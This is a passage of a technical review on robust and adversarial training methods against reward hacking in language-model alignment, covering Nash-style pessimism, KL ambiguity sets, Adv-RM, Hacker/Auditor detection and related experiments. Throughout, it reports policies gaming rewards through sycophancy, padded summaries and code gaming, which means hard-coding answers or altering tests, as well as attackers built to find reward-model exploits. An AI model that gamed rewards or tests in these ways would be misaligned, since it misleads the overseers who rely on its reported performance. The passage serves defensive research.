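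P3O loses some of the theory's protection because it uses a moving average in place of the opponent's best reply. Its objective is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case value, and raising that bound doesn't necessarily raise the worst case. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the two optimization problems aren't equivalent.

The preference player also has influence only while the policy differs from its rival, since two identical policies each win half the time under any preference model. Suppose $\alpha = 0$ and training settles, so the moving average catches up with the policy. The preference player then gains nothing by departing from $\hat P$, and the penalty pulls its predictions back to $\hat P$ wherever the data contain comparisons. This gives the same equilibrium that Nash-EMA targets, except on responses outside the data, where nothing pulls the predictions back. Any lasting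 protection has to come from those responses or from stopping before training settles. Gupta and colleagues did use $\alpha = 0$ in their language-model experiments, arguing that the reference and data policies were similar enough for $\alpha$ to make no difference.

PRPO, the reward-based form, replaces the preference player with a reward model and converts its scores into win probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula. It therefore differs from ordinary training in three ways: the payoff is bounded, the opponent changes, and the reward model is adversarial. If PRPO beats ordinary training, any of these differences could be the reason.

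### The tabular test

Gupta and colleagues tested the objective without these approximations on a problem with three responses, small enough to solve by brute-force search. They varied how often the data included the third response, from never to 20% of the time, and split the rest equally between the other two. They compared three solutions: Nash training on the fitted model, pessimism with an unrestricted rival, and pessimism with a partly restricted rival ($\alpha = 0.1$). They scored each solution by its lowest true win rate against any response the data covered, averaged over ten random seeds.

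When the third response was a poor one, used only 10% of the time in the true equilibrium, the restricted version did consistently well, with the clearest advantage when that response was very rare in the data. When the third response was good, even a little data could lead ordinary Nash training to use it, and pessimism could be a handicap. Gupta and colleagues call the restricted version a "safe default", which is fair for this test. However, the score only counts rivals that the data cover, which are the ones the restricted objective is designed to handle.

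### Robust Nash Alignment

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, define the ambiguity set by its distance from the fitted preference model instead of its fit to the data. If $\hat p_{ij}$ is the fitted probability that response $i$ beats response $j$, the opponent may choose any probabilities $p_{ij}$ for which

$$\sum_{i<j}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-\hat p_{ij}}\right] \le \rho.$$

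This is a Bernoulli-KL ball. It models each comparison as a biased coin, and its radius $\rho$ limits the total KL divergence, in nats (natural-log units), that the opponent can spread across all the comparisons for a prompt.

Finding the worst combination of rival and preference model is hard in general. Once the rival has made its best reply, the remaining problem is to minimise a concave function, which can have many local minima. Ahmed and colleagues therefore solve an easier game with four players. A leader (the policy being trained) plays against a follower (its rival), an adversary changes the preferences, and a multiplier $\gamma$ sets the penalty for each change. The penalty rises when the adversary exceeds its budget and falls when the adversary is under budget.

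For given policies, the adversary's best move is to shift the log-odds of each comparison by an amount inversely proportional to $\gamma$. A shift of one unit lowers a 60% preference to 36%, but a 95% preference only to 87%.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over training approaches the robust optimum, up to an error of $\rho\gamma_{\min}$ plus terms that shrink with more steps. The proof requires $\gamma_{\min}$, the lowest allowed value of $\gamma$, to be at least $1/(4\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the values used in their first experiment, $\rho\gamma_{\min}$ is at least 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about a win probability, which cannot exceed 1. A further assumption removes this term, but they say that their experiments do not verify the guarantees.

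#### Sixty small games

The first experiment used 60 artificial prompts with three responses each. The preferences among the three responses formed a cycle, with one narrow win (51.5% to 54%) and two clear wins (75% to 90%). When the narrow win is 53%, the clear wins are 80% and there is no KL penalty, the Nash equilibrium policy produces each of the two responses in the narrow comparison 48% of the time. If the narrow result reverses, one of those two responses beats both of the others, but the original equilibrium policy produces it less than half the time.

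Ahmed and colleagues compared robust training with a Nash baseline that they call NashMD, which trains on the fixed fitted preferences. They measured the worst-case value within a ball of a given radius. When this radius matched the one used in training, robust training did better on all 60 prompts.

| Training radius | Gain in worst-case value at the same radius | Share of the gap to the optimum closed | Test radii where it did worse than Nash-MD on average |
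|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 91% | none reported |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 96% | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.049 | 97% | 0.05 and 0.10 |

The last column shows that preparing for larger errors than actually occur hurts performance. The policy trained at radius 0.4 beat Nash-MD on none of the prompts at a test radius of 0.05, and on only a quarter of them at 0.10.

These results show that robust training can solve its optimisation problem almost exactly, at least when the inner minimisation is solved exactly. The test errors came from the same kind of ball as the training errors, so the results are not evidence that this is the right problem to solve.

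#### Movie-review continuations

The second experiment used 8,000 opening sentences from IMDb film reviews, each with eight continuations written by a small language model. Scoring rules simulated three groups of annotators, who preferred detailed, concise or balanced text. Training used the average of their preferences. Ahmed and colleagues then changed the preferences at random and counted how often the robust policy's win probability against Nash-MD was at least 50%.

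In the main setting, $\tau = 0.01$, the figures ranged from 76.6% to 98.6% across 25 combinations of training and test radius. The range was similar, 77.5% to 97.4%, when the changes came from reweighting the three groups.

These figures are less impressive than they look because they count wins across altered preference models but ignore the size of each win. A win probability of 50.1% counts as much as one of 90%. Ties also count as wins, so an exact copy of the Nash-MD policy would score 100%.

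The robust policy scored highest when the preferences had changed least, and smaller training radii did better at this setting. This pattern is also odd for a robustness result, so the robust policy's advantage may come partly from something else, such as a different balance between winning and staying near the reference policy.

#### Summaries

In the third experiment, the response set was no longer fixed. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The follower was a separately trained copy of the model, and the adversary was a small neural network that adjusted the preference model's log-odds using seven input features. Training used two kinds of preference model, a general one (PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters) and a Bradley-Terry model. Three outside language models then compared each robust policy's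 summaries with those of Nash-MD-PG on 1,000 posts. The table shows how often they preferred the robust policy.

| Preference model | Policy | Radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | Qwen 1.5B | 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| PairRM | Qwen 1.5B | 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |
| Bradley-Terry | Qwen 1.5B | 0.01 | 49.6% | 50.6% | 76.4% |
| Bradley-Terry | Qwen 1.5B | 0.05 | 57.4% | 59.3% | 56.8% |
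| Bradley-Terry | Gemma 2B | 0.01 | 54.2% | 51.8% | 46.2% |
| Bradley-Terry | Gemma 2B | 0.05 | 64.0% | 72.0% | 58.3% |

Given a margin of error of about 3 points from the choice of posts, the robust policy won five of the six comparisons with PairRM and tied the other. With the Bradley-Terry model, it won eight, tied three and lost one. The advantage is fairly consistent, and the judges took no part in training.

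The best radius depends heavily on the judge, though. With PairRM, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the win rate by 8 points when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge and raised it by 24 points when Nemotron-3 was. The margins of error also don't cover variation between training runs. And because the robust method uses a trained follower instead of Nash-MD-PG's blended opponent, the adversary may not account for all of the improvement.

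These results don't measure reward hacking directly, because the paper used no gold reward and reported no hack rate. It prints four pairs of summaries to illustrate disagreements between judges, and the robust policy's summary is 5 to 14 words longer in every pair. Four hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but language-model judges may favour longer text, so the win rates would be more convincing with a control for length.

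### What it costs to overturn a preference

The Bernoulli-KL ball protects best against errors in close comparisons. To turn a fitted preference $\hat p$ into a tie, the opponent has to spend

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\bigl(4\hat p(1-\hat p)\bigr)$$

nats. A 60% preference costs about 0.02 nats to level, while a 95% preference costs about 0.83, or 41 times as much.

The next table applies this to a prompt with two responses, a good one and a hack that the preference model wrongly favours. The radius is 0.05 and there is no KL penalty. In all four cases, Nash training would produce a policy that always writes the hack.

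| Fitted probability that the hack wins | Cost of turning it into a tie | How often the robust policy writes the hack |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.001 | 56% |
| 60% | 0.020 | 81% |
| 70% | 0.087 | 100% |
| 95% | 0.830 | 100% |

Once the hack's fitted win rate passes about 65%, the opponent can't lower it to 50%, and robust training gives no protection. Below that point, the policy only mixes the hack with other responses. The ball extends in both directions, so it includes models that favour the hack more strongly than the fitted one does, and the opponent can play the hack too. With two responses, the robust policy writes the hack at least half the time if the fitted model prefers it. Restricting the opponent to responses covered by the data, as in the objective of Gupta and colleagues, removes this symmetry when the data do not cover the hack.

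The summarisation experiment shows how small a typical budget is. Ahmed and colleagues report that PairRM's preferences between the trained policies' summaries averaged about 3 units of log-odds, or roughly 95%. Their larger training radius was 0.05 nats per comparison on average. Spread evenly, this would let the adversary lower a 95% preference to about 87%. It could instead lower about one such preference in 17 to 50% and leave the rest unchanged. If PairRM strongly but wrongly favoured some stylistic trick, the adversary could have done little to offset the error.

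The adversary had larger budgets in the artificial games. Ahmed and colleagues say it could not turn the clear wins there into ties because each would take 0.5 nats or more, but their own formula gives 0.14 to 0.51 nats. The adversary could turn one of the clear wins into a tie in about a quarter of these games at radius 0.2, and in about four-fifths at 0.4. The improvements at these radii therefore don't all come from guarding against the narrow result.

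Confident errors are easier to overturn when the set depends on fit to the data. In P3O, changing a prediction worsens the fit more when the comparison is common in the data. Suppose a hack makes up 1% of the responses in the data, so that about 2% of pairs involve it. Lowering the predicted preference for the hack from 95% to 50% in all of those pairs worsens the fit by only about 0.01 nats on average over the data. The opponent can therefore overturn very confident predictions, provided they concern rare responses. A neural preference model can't change its predictions for one rare response without affecting others, so the fit may worsen by more than this.

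Neither set helps with confident errors on common comparisons, such as a consistent preference for longer summaries.

### Building pessimism into the training loss

Some methods solve the opponent's problem with algebra and never train an adversary. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), Liu, Lu and colleagues do this for rewards. Their policy maximises its reward relative to a baseline policy, while the opponent picks a reward model and pays for fitting the data badly:

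$$\max_\pi \min_r\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \eta\,L(r).$$

Here $L(r)$ is the usual loss for fitting a reward model to preference pairs. Suppose the order of the maximum and minimum can be swapped. The best policy for a fixed reward has the exponential form given earlier for ordinary training, so the reward can be written in terms of the policy as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the objective cancels most of it and leaves a single loss to minimise:

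$$\eta\,L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{base}}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)\right] + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the baseline's responses. Adding some imitation of good responses to preference training, a common practice, is therefore a form of pessimism. It works because an uncertain reward model could overrate anything the baseline doesn't write, so the policy keeps the baseline's responses likely. The method takes little compute, but it trains on a fixed set of responses without testing the new policy's own responses.

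POWER-DL, from *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024), also trains on a fixed dataset. When the data contain few comparisons, poor responses can look good and good responses can look bad, and POWER-DL handles these two problems separately. For the first, it maximises a robust reward with a weighted entropy term. For the second, it adjusts the preference labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs gradually lose their influence. Pessimism alone addresses only the first problem and could make the second worse by penalising good responses with little support in the data.

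### Rewards correlated with the proxy

The ambiguity set in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ on the reference policy's behaviour. All of them have the same mean and variance there. Any such reward can be split into $r$ times the proxy and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a component unrelated to the proxy. The opponent chooses the unrelated component so that it penalises whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy. On a standardised scale where the reference policy scores zero, the worst case is

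$$r s - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - s^2},$$

where $s$ is the policy's average proxy reward and $\chi^2$ measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. For a single prompt, $\chi^2$ is the reference policy's average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2$, minus one.

This set penalizes rare responses heavily. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain response 1% of the time, and the proxy scores it three standard deviations above average. Always writing it gives $\chi^2 = 99$. With a correlation of 0.9, its worst-case value is about $-1.4$, worse than not training at all. At the same correlation, a response that the reference policy writes half the time, with a proxy score of 0.8, has a worst-case value of about $+0.46$. Always writing the rare response beats not training in the worst case only if the correlation exceeds about 0.95. The set therefore protects against confident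 errors on rare responses, unlike the Bernoulli-KL ball.

The guarantee depends on $r$, which nobody can measure without access to the true reward. It also does not cover behaviour that the reference policy never produces, because a correlation measured on that policy's behaviour does not limit rewards elsewhere.

The paper compares this method with ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), an earlier method that maximises the proxy with a penalty based on $\chi^2$. Across five environments modelled on real reward-hacking problems, the robust policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's, and their average rewards were higher and less variable over a wide range of correlations. The result for average reward is stronger evidence, because the new method is trained to maximise worst-case reward. Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known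 features, so developers can see which features the worst-case reward penalises.

### Does pessimism only make a policy more cautious?

A stronger KL penalty would be simpler and could partly replace the correlated-proxy objective, whose penalty mostly measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It could not replace pessimism in general, which does more than keep the policy near the reference, as a small example shows.

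Suppose the reference policy writes a plain response 98% of the time, a good response 1% of the time and a hack 1% of the time, and the fitted reward model scores them 0, 2 and 3. After ordinary training with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.5$, the policy writes the hack 73% of the time and the good response 10% of the time. Doubling $\beta$ to 1 reduces these to 16% and 6%. No KL coefficient makes the good response more likely than the hack, because the penalty treats two equally rare responses alike and the hack has the higher score.

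If the plausible reward models agree that the good response scores at least 1.8, but some score the hack as low as $-1$, pessimistic training with $\beta = 0.5$ produces a policy that writes the good response 27% of the time and the hack 0.1% of the time. This policy has moved far from the reference, in a direction the evidence supports. The summarisation runs of Gupta and colleagues fit this account, since P3O and PRPO ended up further from the reference policy than an ordinary reinforcement learning run that had learned to pad its summaries.

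The example works because the models disagree about the hack. Whether they disagree in practice depends on how the developer chooses the set. Ahmed and colleagues suggest choosing the radius with statistical bounds, so that the ball contains every preference model consistent with the data. This accounts for sampling noise, but the ball shrinks as the data grow. With 1,000 independent comparisons of the same two responses, a 95% confidence interval corresponds to a radius of about 0.002 nats. A ball that small includes a model indifferent between the two responses only if the estimated preference is at most 53%. If raters share a bias towards padding, collecting more of their ratings shrinks the ball without removing the bias.

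## Training a reward model against an adversary that looks for its errors

Adversarial reward training searches for the reward model's errors so that they can be repaired, unlike pessimistic training, which guards against errors nobody has located. The adversary is usually a copy of the language model. After each repair, it can train again on the new reward, and the loop continues until the adversary stops finding errors.

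Training a reward model against an adversary works by changing the reward signal, with the aim of improving it. If a policy trained afterwards hacks less, the reward has improved, but this isn't evidence that training a policy against an opponent makes it more robust. In most versions, the final policy is trained in the ordinary way on the repaired reward, and never against the adversary.

### Searching for errors with two reward models

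An ideal attacker would maximise the gap between a response's score and its true quality, but the developer can't compute true quality. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model as a stand-in. If $R_1$ is the reward model under attack and $R_2$ is the second one, their method, Adv-RM, pays the attacker

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

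The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is a penalty large enough that falling below the threshold is the attacker's worst outcome.

Both reward models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the weight on $R_2$, $\lambda$, is between 8 and 12. This heavy weight steers the search towards bad responses. If $\lambda = 10$, a response that scores $+1$ on $R_1$ and $-2$ on $R_2$ gives the attacker a reward of 21. A response that scores $+4$ and $+1$ gives a reward of $-6$ because both models rate it above average, even though their scores also differ by 3. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, the share of successful attacks fell from 93% to 16%, and when they removed the threshold, it fell to zero.

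Adv-RM then keeps only the attacker's responses that $R_1$ scores above the threshold and whose value of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the reference policy's responses. It pairs each of these with one of the reference policy's better-scoring responses and automatically labels the attacker's response as the worse of the two. Each round adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trains a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged set. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded.

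Before this repair, the attacks almost always worked. In one test, a 70-billion-parameter gold reward labelled the data used to train 8-billion-parameter reward models. An attack succeeded if the smaller model scored it above average and the gold reward scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On held-out prompts, every Adv-RM attack succeeded. A policy trained on the same reward for three times longer than was useful succeeded 1.3% of the time.

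Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three large published reward models. Human annotators judged the higher-scoring response worse in 100% of the sampled pairs for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter model. The errors differed between models. One gave high scores to text without punctuation, and another to long answers with gibberish in the middle.

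### When disagreement signals a bad response

Adv-RM treats disagreement between reward models as a sign of error, but disagreement isn't always informative. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data with different random seeds and measured the correlation between the models' disagreement and the gold reward. It was $-0.05$, practically zero, on the reference policy's responses and $-0.70$ on the attacker's responses, where greater disagreement usually meant lower quality.

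Both figures make sense if each reward model's score is the response's quality plus that model's own error. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the quality and leaves the difference between the errors, which for ordinary responses is mostly noise from the random seeds. The attacker's search, however, keeps $R_1$ high and roughly constant whatever the response's quality. The two models therefore disagree most when $R_2$ is very low, usually because the response is bad.

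Some pessimistic methods subtract the disagreement among several reward models from the reward throughout training. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that this may add noise, since most responses early in training are ordinary. Their figure of $-0.70$ comes from responses that the search had selected for disagreement, so it doesn't show that disagreement would flag the milder hacks that a policy learns during ordinary training.

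### Longer training before hacking appears

Bukharin and colleagues next trained 8-billion-parameter policies on the hardened reward models. Outside judges rated the policies better than the initial model for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the tests with a gold reward, the best policy was only slightly better than the best one from ordinary training, and most of the gain came from avoiding the later decline. A developer who could stop ordinary training at its peak would therefore gain little from a hardened reward model. But the peak is hard to identify without a gold reward, and in these tests it came after only about 50 steps.

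Targeted examples seem to help more than random ones. RRM, an earlier method, adds pairs in which one response comes from a different prompt. It did well in these experiments, but training was much more stable with Adv-RM. REFORM, from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), uses a reward model to guide the search for that model's own failures. Its datasets were about 10% larger than the originals, compared with eight times larger for RRM. Its reward models also lost less accuracy when the responses were altered.

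Adding adversarial pairs beyond about 1,000 made Adv-RM's policies worse, perhaps because the attacker's responses resembled each other and the reward model overfitted to them. The full procedure also takes three times as much compute as ordinary training, mainly because each round requires training an attacker.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

Adv-RM barely changed accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, which rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Theory about learned simulators helps explain how policy training could improve so much more. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, study agents that train inside a learned model of their environment and exploit its mistakes. They extend the analysis to reward models, where the objective becomes

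$$\min_{\hat R}\,\max_{\pi}\; \left|V_\pi(R) - V_\pi(\hat R)\right|, \qquad V_\pi(R) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y)\right].$$

The attacker picks the policy whose average reward the learned model $\hat R$ gets most wrong, and the developer picks $\hat R$ to make that worst error as small as possible. Ordinary fitting minimises the error on typical data instead. For single responses, the two are related by

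$$\left|V_\pi(R) - V_\pi(\hat R)\right| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left|R - \hat R\right| \;\le\; \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}\left|R - \hat R\right|,$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration writes a response more often than it appears in the data.

$\kappa$, like coverage in the Nash bounds, is large when a policy can concentrate on rare responses. Suppose the reward model's only error is to overrate a hack by 5 points. If the hack makes up 1% of the data, the average error is 0.05 points. If adding the attacker's responses raises the hack's share to 20%, the average error rises to 1 point, which is large enough to affect how the reward model is fit.

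Dann and colleagues also show how to find the worst policy. They prove that this policy's error is at most a constant times what a policy could earn if its reward at each step were the learned model's error there. Standard reinforcement learning can therefore search for the worst policy. For reward models, this requires knowing $|R - \hat R|$, which Dann and colleagues say must come from human feedback. Adv-RM approximates this error in its search reward by replacing the true reward with $R_2$, and it searches only for responses that $R_1$ overrates.

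Their experiments, which cover control tasks but no language models, show that a learned model can get worse on average while becoming harder to exploit. On a simulated pendulum, their method raised the average prediction error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the hardest regions from 0.178 to 0.081. In a separate test, policies trained only inside their simulators performed almost as well as possible on all four tasks, while those trained inside standard simulators failed on three.

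Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found a similar pattern with language models. They don't train an attacker. During reward model training they alter each response slightly, for example by swapping words or inserting an unrelated sentence, and penalise the reward model if the altered version scores higher:

$$w\,\max\bigl(0,\; R(x, y_{\text{altered}}) - R(x,y)\bigr)^2.$$

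The weight $w$ sets the strength of the training. They combined several kinds of alteration, including small shifts in the model's internal representation of the words, which use a different loss. They then trained 8-billion-parameter policies on the hardened reward models and used a language model to compare them with policies trained on an ordinary reward model. Across two training strengths and two KL coefficients, the policies trained on hardened reward models won about 52% to 53% of comparisons, counting ties as half, a small but statistically significant advantage. At the higher strength, the hardened reward model fitted held-out preference data worse than the ordinary one but still produced better policies.

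Policies trained on the hardened reward models also stayed closer to the reference policy, but that alone probably doesn't explain their advantage. With the ordinary reward model, doubling the KL coefficient reduced the policy's lead over the initial model from 16 percentage points to 12. Tamber and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of less reward hacking. This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they had no gold reward for the policies and did not measure a hack rate.

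### A detector trained against a hacker

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a detector to use with it. The attacker, called the Hacker, is a language model that looks for exploits. The detector, called the Auditor, is a small neural network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good.

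The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The good examples are preferred responses from the original data, checked against a measure of true performance on each task. The bad examples come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring responses really are good, so Beigi and colleagues select them with the score

$$S = (1 - \text{alignment}) \times \text{excess reward}.$$

The excess reward is the gap between the scores of the Hacker's response and the preferred response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, the excess is 2. The alignment compares directions in the reward model's activations, and is 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. A response is suspicious if its excess reward is very high and its alignment is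 low.

The Hacker's reward is the proxy reward plus $0.5\log A$, with a KL penalty, where $A$ is the probability the Auditor assigns to a response being genuine. If $A$ is 1%, the Hacker loses 2.3 points. The Auditor is then frozen, and an ordinary policy trains on the gated reward $R \times A^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ equal to 2 or 3. With $\gamma = 2$, a response with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81% of its reward, while one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4%. The gate works as a penalty only if rewards are positive, because shrinking a negative reward towards zero raises it.

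The attacker and the final policy need different rewards. When Beigi and colleagues trained their attacker, the Hacker, on the same gated reward as the final policy, the share of its responses that were verified exploits fell from 71% to 44%, because good responses also score well under that reward.

The experiments covered three kinds of hacking: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), overlong summaries, and code gaming (passing visible tests by hard-coding answers or altering the tests). The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, and its last column shows the share of programming problems solved on hidden tests. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

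| Training | Sycophancy | Summary length (tokens) | Code gaming | Helpfulness | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 70.1 | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 72.8 | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 | 36.8% |
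| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three kinds of hacking the most while keeping nearly all of PPO's helpfulness. The methods ranked in the same order on the other two 7-billion-parameter models. Adv-RM also did better than a KL penalty on every measure here, which is useful confirmation from a separate group.

How the Auditor learned is a more likely reason for its lead over retraining than the one Beigi and colleagues give. The Auditor repeatedly faced a Hacker that was trying to evade it, and its good examples had passed checks against true performance. Beigi and colleagues say that a policy can eventually get around a one-time repair, whereas the Auditor works continuously. But they freeze the Auditor during policy training, so the gated reward is just as fixed as a retrained reward model.

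Some of the reduction also comes from gating itself, because multiplying rewards by a number below 1 makes the KL penalty relatively stronger even if the detector is poor. In one variant, Beigi and colleagues trained the Auditor on randomly chosen bad examples, and it could barely tell good responses from exploits. Its AUC, the probability of ranking a random good response above a random exploit, was 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. Policies trained with this variant still had lower hack rates than PPO, at 49% for sycophancy and 40% for code gaming, and slightly lower rates than PPO with a KL penalty. Comparing the full Auditor with this variant therefore measures the benefit of detection better than comparing it with PPO.

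The full Auditor's average AUC was 0.82. Beigi and colleagues also report that it misclassified 4% to 9% of good responses and exploits with high proxy rewards. Error rates that low would require an AUC of at least 0.85 for sycophancy and 0.89 for the other tasks, but the reported values were 0.79 to 0.84. The error rates and AUCs therefore can't come from the same responses, and the error rates were probably measured on an easier set.

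### Transfer between kinds of hacking

Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker only on code gaming and found that its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it was never rewarded for sycophancy. Learning one exploit can therefore make a model more likely to use others, which makes it more valuable to catch exploits early.

Detection transferred less evenly. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or length detected the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, close to their results on the task they were trained on. When code gaming was either the training or the test task, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62.

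The effect on policies followed the same pattern. An Auditor trained on length reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, nearly as far as one trained on sycophancy (38.4%). An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%. The sycophancy-trained Auditor detected code gaming at close to chance, so much of the smaller drop could come from weaker rewards. Training one Auditor on all three tasks worked almost as well as training separate ones, so a developer can cover several known kinds of hacking with one Auditor, but protection against an unfamiliar kind is much less certain.

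### Errors the attacker doesn't reach

An attacker may fail to find errors only because it searched badly. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attacker no longer succeeded, but a stronger attacker, or one starting from a different model, might have kept finding errors. Their attacks on one large reward model also transferred weakly or not at all to the others, so a developer can't assume that a shared collection of exploits will expose a new reward model's errors.

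Tamber and colleagues measured this limit by attacking their hardened 3-billion-parameter reward models with long automated searches. Combined training reduced the success rate of simple character and word edits from 93% to 63%. The training did not include attacks that substituted plausible words, and their success rate fell only from 99% to 97%, although they needed more edits. A model's resistance to the attacks it was trained on is therefore weak evidence of general robustness.

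Attackers that start from a fluent language model tend to write fluent text. Beigi and colleagues use a KL penalty to keep the Hacker's responses plausible. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) argues that known reward hacking mostly exploits superficial features of meaningful text, but that reward models can also fail on text that isn't language. Fluent attackers will tend to miss those failures. This may matter little at first, because the final policy starts out writing similar text and also has a KL penalty. It matters more if the penalty is weak or the training run is long.

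An attacker that only writes responses also can't find weaknesses in the test programs and computer systems around an agent. In their language-model experiments, these three groups used policies with only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Bukharin and colleagues found errors in a 340-billion-parameter reward model, but the reward models they repaired had 8 billion.

### Labels from a second imperfect model

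Adv-RM can't easily find errors that both reward models share. If both give a padded response $+2$, then with $\lambda = 10$ the attacker gets a reward of $2 - 20 = -18$ and learns to avoid padding. The bias remains in the reward, where the final policy can exploit it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results on sycophancy and code gaming to shared biases. Adv-RM can still reduce such biases, since it shortened summaries considerably in the comparison above. But its search method gives no reason to expect this, so it may be a side effect of the particular examples the attacker produced.

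A more capable judge can also share the reward model's errors. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama 405B to check whether the high-scoring responses in their attacks were worse. It rated them worse in 99% of pairs for the reward model built on Gemma and 82% for the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. For the reward model built on Llama, it did so in only 24% of pairs, while human annotators did so in 83%. One explanation is that the judge and the reward model inherited similar weaknesses from the same model family.

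Adv-RM labels every surviving attack as the worse response, but for the 340-billion-parameter model, human annotators did not confirm this in about a fifth of pairs. Training on such labels could also teach a reward model to penalise responses that are unusual but good. Two rounds produce only about 2,000 pairs, so people could check at least a large sample.

Wang and colleagues describe APO, which alternates between updating the reward model and the language model without new human labels at every step. They argue that such loops need either outside preferences or strong adversarial competition to avoid reinforcing errors. The results with Llama 405B suggest that competition alone is not enough if the labels come from a related model.

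### Cycling and stopping early

Correcting one error in a reward model can bring back another. If the model stops overrating flattery but starts overrating padding again, the attacker can switch back to padding, and the cycle can repeat. Adv-RM reduces this risk by keeping all earlier pairs and training each new reward model from scratch on the full set.

Beigi and colleagues store up to 1,000 of the Hacker's past responses that evaded the Auditor and mix them into the Auditor's training. They also update the Auditor only when the Hacker is evading it, so that neither gets too far ahead. These precautions made a moderate difference. Cutting the store to 250 responses raised code gaming from 18.4% to 25.0% and sycophancy from 36.4% to 40.7%.

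Dann and colleagues prove that their version of the game converges if both players have low regret and a KL penalty keeps the attacker's data close to a fixed distribution. As with self-play, the guarantee applies to the average of the models over time, not the latest one. They also assume that the loss is convex in the learned model, but it is not convex in a neural network's parameters.

Even if the loop between the attacker and the reward model converges, the final policy still trains on a fixed reward and can find errors that the attacker missed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that avoids this by continuing the search during policy training. A language model periodically reads the policy's responses and writes penalties for bad behaviours that the reward model seems to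 favour, and a judge applies these penalties to every response. The policy itself acts as the attacker, so the search targets the errors it is currently exploiting.

In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Dynalize allowed longer training and gave better results on those benchmarks. It still helped after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the behaviours Dynalize had found. This fits Beigi and colleagues' finding that a separate detector can help more than retraining. But the penalties depend on a language model detecting the bad behaviour, so a hack that this model also misses would go unpenalised.

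## Language-model experiments that compare Nash, minimax and ordinary training

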